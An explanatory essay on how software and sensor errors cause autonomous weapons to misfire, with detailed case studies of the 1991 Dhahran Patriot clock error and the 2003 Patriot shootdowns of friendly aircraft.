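# Programming and sensor errors in autonomous weapons, and why distance from the operator makes them worse

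## How an autonomous weapon engages a target, and where errors enter

An autonomous weapon is one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person, the operator, has activated it. The operator can sometimes watch the weapon afterwards or stop it. Some autonomous weapons are decades old. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, count missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar emissions and even landmines among them. Newer ones include drones that recognize vehicles with a camera and a small onboard computer.

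A software fault, a misleading sensor reading or a mistaken identification can cause any autonomous weapon to attack the wrong target, such as a friendly aircraft or a civilian car, and the operator may be too far away, out of contact or too slow to prevent it. Much of the public evidence about such errors comes from accidents involving highly automated weapons that had a crew, because armed forces investigated those accidents and published the findings.

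### What counts as autonomous

The US Department of Defense, in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy that officials cite as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition covers weapons that an operator can override. A gun with a stop button is therefore autonomous if it fires without waiting for anyone's approval. The directive's name for such a gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, meaning that its design lets a person end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. (An engagement is one use of force by the weapon against one target.)

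Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that this definition dates from 2012, and that the 2023 revision only dropped the word "human" before "operator" while defining an operator as a person. The wording may still change, since a presidential memo of June 2026 requires an updated directive (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026).

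The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". After a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers a strike based on a generalized "target profile", so the user does not choose or even know the specific target, or the exact time and place. A more recent ICRC position paper (2026) nearly matches the American wording, "once activated, can select and engage one or more targets", and repeats that the user cannot know these details. This matters for errors because the operator approves a description, and the weapon later finds something that fits it.

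Governments have been working towards a shared definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems through a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The draft in the group's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applies if a person sets the parameters of the target. At the September 2026 session, the chair explained that it also applies if a person names a class of targets and the weapon picks the objects within it (United Nations transcript, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript (2026).

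None of these definitions requires artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood point out that the American one includes purely mechanical devices, and they contrast it with much narrower definitions, such as a former British one that counted only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" as autonomous. The broad definition is more useful for studying errors because a machine that follows four simple rules can also kill the wrong people, and the cause is often easier to find than in a more complex machine.

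### Remote control and last-mile guidance

A person actively controls a remotely operated weapon from somewhere else. That person may be on another continent and still choose every target, so physical distance alone doesn't make a weapon autonomous. Self-navigation doesn't make it autonomous either. If a drone finds its own way to a town when the enemy jams satellite navigation, then waits for someone to approve a target, it has no autonomy in choosing what to attack.

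In last-mile guidance, which is closer to the boundary between autonomous and operator-controlled weapons, a person picks the target and software flies the drone through the final approach, usually because the radio link is likely to fail near the ground or near a jammer. According to Ukraine's defence ministry, the operator of one Ukrainian interceptor drone selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the system then guides the interceptor (Outlook India, 2026). Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, also distinguish "last mile targeting" from systems that are autonomous throughout an engagement.

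Under the directive, such a weapon is semi-autonomous. It may track, identify and prioritize targets, time its shot and home in on its own, as long as an operator has selected the individual target or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but all tanks of a given model are not, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model is autonomous.

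The same category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which need no guidance from the crew after launch, and missiles that lock on to a target only once they are in flight. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are the ones the operator selected. This boundary is odd because it depends on the crew's conduct rather than the missile's hardware. If a second vehicle drives into the seeker's view before it switches on, a missile that locks on in flight selects between two objects without any instruction about which one to hit.

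### One engagement, step by step

An unintended engagement occurs when an autonomous weapon attacks a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. The directive's definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, such as a blast that kills too many bystanders around a correctly chosen target.

In a hypothetical case, an operator sends a drone to patrol ten kilometres of road for one hour and attack any tank it finds. The drone carries a daylight camera, a heat camera, a satellite-navigation receiver and one warhead. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the British disarmament organization Article 36, gives a simple account of how such a weapon engages a target, in which sensors acquire data, algorithms classify the data against pre-encoded profiles, and actuators apply force, and no person evaluates the data before the strike. In more detail, the process has six steps,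 though real weapons merge some and repeat others many times a second.

The first is sensing. The cameras turn light and heat into images, and the receiver turns satellite signals into a position. A sensory error is missing, false or distorted input, or a set of readings that the software wrongly combines into one object. Fog blocks the daylight camera's view. A metal roof that has been in the sun all day looks like a warm engine. An enemy transmitter imitates the satellite signals, which is called spoofing, and shifts the drone's computed position by several kilometres, so it patrols the wrong road. The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, alongside software coding errors, so a weapon that an enemy has fooled counts as having failed even if every part of it works.

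Next, the software has to detect objects in the image. It compares each patch of the image with its surroundings and reports the patches that stand out. A very sensitive detector will report false detections, such as a reflection off a wet road, while a less sensitive one will miss a tank under a camouflage net. False detections matter because later steps can assign them a speed and a category.

A single detection doesn't show how fast an object is moving, so the tracker links detections from successive images into one track and predicts where the object will be next. It adds speed multiplied by elapsed time to the last known position, so a clock error makes the predicted position wrong. For a truck moving at 20 metres per second, half a second of clock error shifts the prediction by 10 metres, which may be enough to put the car behind it in the middle of the search window. A track can also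 pass from one object to another. If a tank drives behind a barn and a bus comes out on the far side, a tracker set up to find one object there may attach the bus to the tank's track and label it "tank".

During classification, the software compares a detected object with the target profile. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. The ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* gives the examples of the shape of a military vehicle and the movement of a person. The software may misclassify an object because the road looks different from the pictures it was trained on, which engineers call distribution shift. The profile can also be too loose. "Hot, tracked and longer than six metres" fits both a tank and a large excavator, so the drone can attack a building site even though its software matched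 the excavator to the profile correctly.

Even a narrow target profile omits relevant information. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes a profile as a "generalized approximation of a type of target". A tank's outline, for example, doesn't show that the operator's own side captured the tank yesterday.

After finding a match, the weapon checks whether it is permitted to fire. The object must be inside the patrol area, the time limit must not have expired, the match must be good enough, and nothing may mark the object as friendly. These checks depend on accurate data, so a spoofed position will pass the check on the patrol area. The check for friendly aircraft often relies on identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query to which a friendly aircraft sends a coded reply. A missing reply is harder to handle, because the aircraft may be hostile or may have a broken transponder. The designers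 have to decide beforehand whether the weapon will treat it as hostile.

Then the drone dives, and its seeker is meant to keep the target in the centre of the picture. Smoke or a second hot engine can pull the seeker away, so that the drone hits the wrong vehicle even though the decision to fire was correct. Last-mile guidance has the same weakness, because software also flies the final approach there. Designers must decide what the drone does when it loses its target. If it searches for something similar instead of breaking off, it is selecting a target itself, whatever the operator chose earlier.

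### Faulty code and faulty specifications

Programming errors can enter at any of these steps. The code may not follow its specification, the document that sets out what the software should do, or it may correctly follow a specification that is wrong. These two kinds of error call for different remedies.

Suppose a drone's specification allows it to attack only inside a patrol area defined by four corner points. If a programmer swaps latitude and longitude in one line, the drone computes an area somewhere else. The code then violates the specification, and a tester who compares the drone's behaviour with that document has a fair chance of catching the error.

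Now suppose the programmer made no such mistake, but nobody specified what the drone should do when it loses the satellite signal. The software keeps using the last position it had, so when the wind carries the drone over a village, the software still places it inside the area. The software passed every test because the testers derived their tests from the same incomplete specification.

The directive's definition of failure covers both forms, since it includes an inability to perform "as intended or designed". A weapon can work exactly as designed and still do something no commander intended. In practice the two forms can be hard to tell apart. If the specification reads "near the road" and a programmer sets the limit at 200 metres, it is not obvious who made the error when the weapon strikes a farmhouse 150 metres from the road.

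### Thresholds and rare targets

Recognition software usually produces a score, say between 0 and 1, for how well an object fits the target profile. The designers choose a decision threshold, and the weapon treats everything that scores above it as a target. If the profile describes tanks, a bus that scores above the threshold is a false positive and a tank that scores below it is a false negative. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, so to reduce both, the designers need better sensors, better software or another source of information.

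A very high threshold would make false negatives more likely, and for a gun defending a ship, a false negative may mean that an incoming missile gets through. In the glossary of its directive, the Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the objectives of the mission, and states that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

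At a given threshold, the share of detections that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the weapon scans. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the road and 10 of them are military. If the recognition software detects 95% of military vehicles and raises a false alarm on 1% of civilian ones, it will flag, on average, 9.5 military vehicles and about 100 civilian ones. Only about 9% of the vehicles it labels military will actually be military.

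If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of identifications that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). The table shows variations of the same invented example.

| Setting | Military vehicles in 10,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct identifications | False identifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 10 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | about 100 | about 9% |
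| Ordinary traffic, higher threshold | 10 | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | about 10 | about 44% |
| Front line | 5,000 | 95% | 1% | 4,750 | 50 | about 99% |

The software in the first and last rows is identical. A commander who has seen it be right 99 times in 100 at the front could reasonably trust it, but that trust would be badly misplaced on a civilian road. For the software to be right 95 times in 100 in ordinary traffic, at the original detection rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 20,000.

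Not every false identification leads to an attack, because the rule that permits fire may stop some of them and a drone with one warhead can strike only once. But if that drone attacks the first vehicle it labels military, and the vehicles pass in random order, the odds are about ten to one that it hits a civilian vehicle. Taking more pictures helps less than one might expect, because whatever made a bus look like a tank in the first picture is probably still there in the second.

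### Three senses of distance

An operator who notices a false identification in time can sometimes stop the attack. "Distance" refers to three different things that make this harder.

Distance in the plain sense means that the operator is physically far from the weapon. Someone standing next to a gun can look up and see an airliner, but someone at a screen 500 kilometres away has only what the weapon's sensors send back. If the error began in the sensors, it will appear on the screen too.

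Loss of communication is separate from this. Jamming, a hill between the aerials or a deliberate order to keep radio silence can cut a weapon's connection to its operator, a state engineers call lost link. An operator two kilometres away may then be unable to do anything, while a colleague on another continent with a good satellite connection can cancel an attack. The weapon's designers or operator decide in advance whether it will circle, return, land or carry on after losing the link.

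The last sense is about time. Some events happen too fast for a person to interrupt, even one on the spot with a working control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on limits for autonomous weapons, refers to "a machine speed beyond human intervention". A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and first appears on the radar 3 kilometres out arrives in ten seconds. In that time, an automatic gun has to detect it, classify it and open fire. If the gun has mistaken a friendly helicopter for a missile, the operator has to see the label, doubt it, check it against something else and reach the switch before the first burst.

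## A clock error in a Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

On the evening of 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a warehouse near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 of the American soldiers using it as a barracks. A battery of Patriots, an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, was protecting the air base nearby. The battery never fired, most likely because of a clock error of about a third of a second.

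The Patriot battery failed to fire, so this case is a false negative and not an unintended engagement. The battery also had a crew. The case is still useful here because the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the software down to individual machine instructions and published the numbers, so we can trace a tiny arithmetic error to the weapon's failure.

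### The range gate

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains how the system confirmed a target. The radar first scanned its whole beam. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer calculated a range gate, the area of sky where the object should appear next, and ignored everything outside it. An object inside the gate counted as a confirmed Scud. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that reconstructs the failure, states that if the gate was empty, the software dismissed the original detection as false.

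To place the gate, the computer needed the object's last position, its velocity and the time since the last detection. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, so a clock error of a hundredth of a second moves the gate by 17 metres. The Patriot's designers had planned for Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 miles per hour. At that top speed, the same error would move the gate 40% as far. They had also expected each battery to stay in one place for only a few hours. In the Gulf, the Army generally put batteries in permanent positions, and the one that failed had run continuously for more than four days.

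### A tenth of a second in binary

The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. The software multiplied that count by 0.1 to get seconds. Computers store numbers in binary, and 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.00011001100..., with the pattern 1100 repeating forever.

The computer's registers, which held numbers during a calculation, were 24 bits long. That left room for 23 binary digits after the point, so the software stored 0.1 as 0.00011001100110011001100 and dropped the rest. The stored number is too small by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, so the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds with each tick. Over a hundred hours, or 3,600,000 ticks, the error grew to about 0.343 seconds.

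The first three columns of the table below come from GAO. The fourth gives the shift recalculated from the Scud speed in GAO's text. The last is scaled in proportion to running time from an Israeli measurement, a shift of 20% of the gate after eight hours.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Gate shift, GAO (metres) | Gate shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) | Shift as share of gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
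| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 | 250% |

Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. That happens after about 20 hours, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The two columns in metres differ because GAO's figures all fit a speed of 2,000 metres per second, although GAO doesn't state or explain it. *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023), a blogger's worked exercise, uses the same speed and also gets 687 metres. The discrepancy doesn't change the outcome, because whichever speed is right, the shift grows in proportion to the running time and is five times the limit after 100 hours.

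According to the same exercise, if the programmers had rounded 0.1 to the nearest available value instead of cutting off the digits, the error after 100 hours would have been 0.086 seconds, a quarter of the actual error. At that rate the shift would have reached 50% after about 80 hours, so the battery would still have failed that evening.

### A correction that reached only part of the program

A slow clock does not fully explain the failure, because the gate depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are slow by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. The mathematician Robert Skeel noticed this problem. According to his *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), programmers adapting the software to fast ballistic missiles had added a routine that converted clock time more accurately, but they did not insert it in all of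 the half a dozen or so places that needed it.

Suppose two pulses are one second apart and the battery has been running for 100 hours. The old conversion puts them at 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds. Both times are wrong, but the difference between them is right to within a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than two millimetres. If the new routine converts only the second time, the result is 360,001.0000 seconds, and the computer calculates an interval of 1.3433 seconds. It then places the gate too far along the Scud's path, by the distance the missile travels in about a third of a second.

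Skeel cites "further inquiries" for this but doesn't say who answered them, and GAO, which did read the code, mentions only the loss of precision. The arithmetic supports his account, since a truncated value used consistently could not have moved the gate by hundreds of metres. If he is right, both kinds of programming error were present. The code was faulty because calls to the new routine were missing, and the specification was faulty because it assumed that nobody would run a battery for days.

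### Two weeks of warning

The Patriot had no built-in data recorder. External recorders existed, but American commanders declined to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received their data, which showed the 20% shift after eight hours.

The office corrected the software in response to the finding and released a new version on 16 February. But officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users ran their systems for less than eight hours at a time. They never did the simple arithmetic to work out from the data when a battery would stop tracking altogether.

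According to GAO, the office warned users on 21 February that "very long run times" could shift the gate and told them that a software change was coming. The message did not define "very long." The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), an earlier account based on Army documents obtained by the Associated Press, reported that no alert went to operators. GAO's later and more detailed review is probably more reliable, but a crew that received the message would have learned little from it about what to do.

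The crew needed to restart the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. But crews had some reason to keep a battery running. The Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* records that on 16 February a Scud came down in the harbour at Al Jubayl, about 500 feet from ammunition stored on a pier, while the Patriot battery there was down for maintenance. Without a figure for how long the system could safely run, a commander could not judge whether the risk of inaccuracy justified shutting it down for a minute or more.

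According to Saǧlam, the tapes carrying the corrected software left the United States on 23 February without the highest delivery priority and reached Riyadh the next day. They arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

### The evening of the attack

Two batteries were in range of the Scud, but one was out of operation. Saǧlam writes that the crew of the other, Alpha Battery, was expecting the missile because a unit closer to Iraq had tracked it as it passed. Alpha's screens showed no target. Major Larry Hollars, the battalion commander, was watching a monitor in an underground bunker and could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking the Scud when it was about 20 miles from the air base. At GAO's figure for its speed, the Scud would cover that distance in roughly 20 seconds, which was too little time to restart the computer even if an officer had guessed the cause immediately.

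The operators were present, alert and forewarned, and they had a working connection to the weapon. They still could not correct the error, because they relied on the computer that had discarded the target to show them what was in the sky.

The Army never established the cause with certainty, partly because nobody had recorded the battery's data. One early official explanation was that the Scud had begun to tumble, which put it outside the limits for an attack. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991), a newsgroup post that summarizes a magazine article, reports a retired Army officer's view that the missile was faster than the software allowed for. Army investigators concluded that the clock error was the most likely cause, and GAO's own check of the code supported their conclusion.

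It is also uncertain whether the battery would have saved the soldiers if a correct clock had given it the chance to fire. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, studied news footage of engagements and found many examples of Patriots missing Scuds and a few of Patriots hitting them without destroying the warhead.

### Patriots that fired at nothing

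A month earlier, the Patriot had the opposite problem, and batteries mistakenly fired at targets that did not exist, using 22 missiles by one count and 24 by another. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, stray signals from friendly radar aircraft, jamming equipment and airport radars entered the back of the Patriot's radar unit in the first week of the war, and software flaws let the system treat them as incoming missiles. Computers were directing the batteries' responses and the soldiers had no part in the decision to fire, so the Patriot in that mode meets the definition of an autonomous weapon.

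The units later switched to a manual mode, in which operators decided when to fire. Engineers also changed the software and put makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars. The Department of Defense found no firings at false targets after 23 January and thinks the technical fixes were probably responsible, so the episode is weak evidence that manual control prevented such firings.

The clock error could in principle also have led to a wrongful attack. The system treated any object inside the gate as a confirmed Scud, so if a misplaced gate had contained some other fast object, the system could have confirmed the wrong target. Running time matters just as much in that case. After one hour the gate had moved by only 2.5% of its size, so a short trial would have given testers little reason to worry, even though the system would fail within its first full day of running.

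### Ding's explanation

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) examines how armed forces buy software and how contractors develop it, whereas most accounts of military accidents concentrate on the people using the weapon. In the usual "waterfall" process, officials fix the requirements at the start, the contractor designs and builds the system, and the soldiers who will use it have little say until the final tests, when changing the design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing controls, leaves dangerous uses undiscovered and makes known faults hard to repair. Dhahran is his example of an undiscovered use, since developers familiar with field operations would have known that crews might leave a battery on for days.

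He contrasts this with normal accident theory, which holds that complex systems with tightly linked parts will inevitably have accidents. In his view, such theories start too late, once a system is in service, and so leave out the contractors and the early design choices. He says Dhahran was not a "normal" accident, because technicians understood the fault and had already written a fix. He also denies that the Army could have prevented it by improving its culture or structure, the remedy that scholars of "high reliability organizations" tend to favour.

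Ding's point about the fix is convincing, but his dismissal of the Army's own organization is harder to accept. Between 11 and 25 February, the Project Office had the data and a channel to the users, so it could have told every battery to restart every eight hours, without any new software. Ding might answer that officials left out the number of hours because they were so cut off from the crews, which is his original complaint, but then the Army's organization needed to change as well as its contractor's.

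Ding also uses Dhahran only as an illustration. He tests the theory on four other cases, including the Patriots that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. One case is a success: the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers fixed an outage within 12 hours with users' help. Ding recommends this kind of frequent revision with constant feedback.

The Patriot's history gives that recommendation mixed support. The Project Office modified the software six times during the conflict. Saǧlam reports that in 1990 the Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, took less than a week to assess and incorporate the change that let the Patriot intercept Scuds. If Skeel is right, a modification of this sort caused the fatal inconsistency between an old routine and a new one, each of which would have been harmless alone. Such a failure would be close to what normal accident theory predicts. Faster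 updates would have brought the correction to Dhahran sooner, but they also give programmers more opportunities to change a calculation in one place and miss it in another. A long test run after each change might have caught the drift, but GAO mentions an endurance test only among the measures that followed the attack.

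## Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado bomber and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. The Patriot system twice reported a missile where there was none, the opposite of its failure at Dhahran in 1991, when a clock error probably made it discard a real missile.

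How much a Patriot crew controlled depended on the battery's mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that an operator has to authorize each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it, which makes the Patriot an autonomous weapon. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the two shootdowns.

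### The Tornado over Kuwait

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British board of inquiry's investigation. The board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, ZG710 was the second of two Tornados returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait.

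The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar emissions, coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) query got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they launched a missile that hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

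The Patriot's computer recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards the battery met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. On this account the error was in the specification, because the software correctly matched the aircraft to a target profile that was too loose.

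IFF works in several modes, including Mode 4, which is encrypted, and Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. A Mode 4 reply would still have prevented the classification and the attack. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout, but the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any query during the mission. The ground crew had tested its Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. The most likely explanation was a power failure that might not show up in the cockpit. The aircrew had no reason to use the procedures for flying home with a broken IFF.

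The battery could not query the Tornado in Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. How much it mattered depends on the fault in the aircraft, since a power failure that disabled the whole transponder would also have prevented a Mode 1 reply.

The board also listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that the weapon was autonomous. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The soldiers were with their weapon and could control it, but they lacked headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that with this picture they would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Poor communications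 may also explain the missing Mode 1 codes.

It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The board says about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting the system to its soldiers, gives less than 10 seconds. They may be measuring different periods, but neither states when its count begins. A press report in the AI Incident Database puts the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", when the missile struck. Those figures can't both be right, because they imply a speed of 960 miles per hour for an aircraft coming in to land. The length of time matters because the crew might have been able to ask the nearby battery about the contact if they had a minute, but in ten seconds they could only have decided whether to believe the display.

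The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had also focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. Waiting would have been dangerous if the contact had been an anti-radiation missile, so the breadth of the criteria for identifying one was important. Narrower criteria would have produced fewer false alarms and made it safer to fire early.

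US Central Command, which investigated separately, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, and it found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes, because they did not stop a crew from firing on a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame. The British explanation is better because transponders do fail, and a system that treats a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility needs another way to protect friendly aircraft when that happens.

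### An F-16 pilot fires on a Patriot

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. The other battery had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile. Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*, citing Central Command, reported no American casualties.

According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, the F-16 pilot attacked the battery believing it was an enemy one, so the confirmed misidentification was human. It is less clear whether the Patriot had also misclassified the F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claimed that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and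 left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to notice a wrong identification, but the claim is unconfirmed and comes from a weak source.

Other aircrews shared the F-16 pilot's worry about Patriots. The National Interest's *Fact* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that more than a few aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, release radar-reflecting chaff and call the airborne controllers to make a Patriot battery break its lock. A radar lock does not prove that the battery misclassified the aircraft, but these episodes suggest that batteries may have treated friendly aircraft as possible targets on more occasions than the two shootdowns.

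### The F/A-18 and the false missile

In his last e-mail home, Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named American Patriot missiles among his top concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala as he and another F/A-18 were returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the summary that Central Command released 20 months after the shootdown. One battery took White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it and the troops it was defending were the target. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two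 missiles. The summary did not explain why the aircraft had looked like a much faster missile.

Hawley gives his own explanation, which is not an official finding. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, which gave the commanders a second look at each target. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, a record of a moving object that isn't there. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command centre, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but he either did not know or forgot under pressure that the batteries below him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and the system fired when the first launcher became ready.

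The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type of Patriot missile that turns on its own seeker as it nears its target's predicted position and destroys the target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

The two accounts differ on what the radars detected and what order was given. According to Central Command, the radars detected a real aircraft and the operators mistook it for a missile. In Hawley's account, the sensors reported an object that did not exist, and the aircraft became the target only when the missile's seeker searched for one. Central Command also described an order to launch, whereas Hawley describes an order to get ready that resulted in a launch. Hawley himself wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the F/A-18, and his account of the false track appeared ten years later. The Defense Science Board warned that the data are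 often insufficient to establish the exact causes of the 2003 incidents, and its warning probably applies here.

Whichever version is right, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose each battery reports a false missile in one hour out of every 1,000. If the causes are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour about once in a million hours, and a second report is very strong confirmation. If a single source of interference affects both radars, the second report adds almost nothing. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one fault makes several systems fail in the same way. The public accounts do not show whether the same interference reached both batteries, but nobody at the command centre could safely have ruled this out.

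The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after the launch, when a crew can still stop a missile in flight. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted, and Hawley thinks the board's recommendation relied on hindsight. Hawley also considers the standby rule a poor safeguard. It was meant to add a human decision before firing, but the only control for carrying out that decision also had another function.

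### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The same batteries did well against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board found that Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they protected. It judged eight of the engagements successful by conservative criteria and the ninth probably successful. According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, crews held fire on another six because of where they were going to land. None of the attacking missiles caused damage or loss of life. This record is much clearer than the disputed one from 1991, though the board noted that these missiles were relatively slow and did not break up in flight like the earlier Scuds.

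Two of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft, which is the 18% fratricide rate given in Hawley's 2007 report. Fratricide is the military term for attacks on one's own side. With so few engagements, one fewer shootdown would have lowered the rate to 10%.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war. The board compared these with the nine missile engagements and gave a ratio of 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile, although the exact division gives about 4,600. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, units had potentially millions of occasions to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very low chance of error on each could lead to a shootdown. Measured against sorties, the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft in 20,000, which sounds far better than 18%. Both figures are correct, just as the recognition software in the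 earlier example of the patrolled road could be accurate and still mostly flag civilian vehicles. An operator deciding whether to fire at a missile symbol needs a figure closer to the 18%.

The board found shortfalls in IFF, information sharing and the way crews operated the Patriot. It found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" and that many training exercises had already shown this. The board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. It recommended fixing Mode 4 and adding protection that does not depend on it, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

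The lack of shared information went beyond the battery with the missing communications equipment. The board wrote that a battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone". Patriots, radar aircraft and Navy ships did not have the links or software to routinely exchange data and match their tracks, although people tended to assume that they were doing this.

The Patriot worked largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust its software. Automatic operation makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when there is little time to act and most incoming objects are hostile, but in 2003 nearly everything in the air was friendly. The board wanted operators to have more control over major actions, which meant changing the software, the displays and the training.

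### Why a person at the console did not prevent the errors

Hawley traces the trouble to the origin of the automatic mode. An engineer at the main contractor told him that its engagement logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space, in a war so terrible that commanders would accept almost any risk of error. The Patriot works lower down, where there are many more objects, many of them ambiguous. Early studies, including Hawley's, supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and crews had guidance not to use it when the Patriot entered service in 1984.

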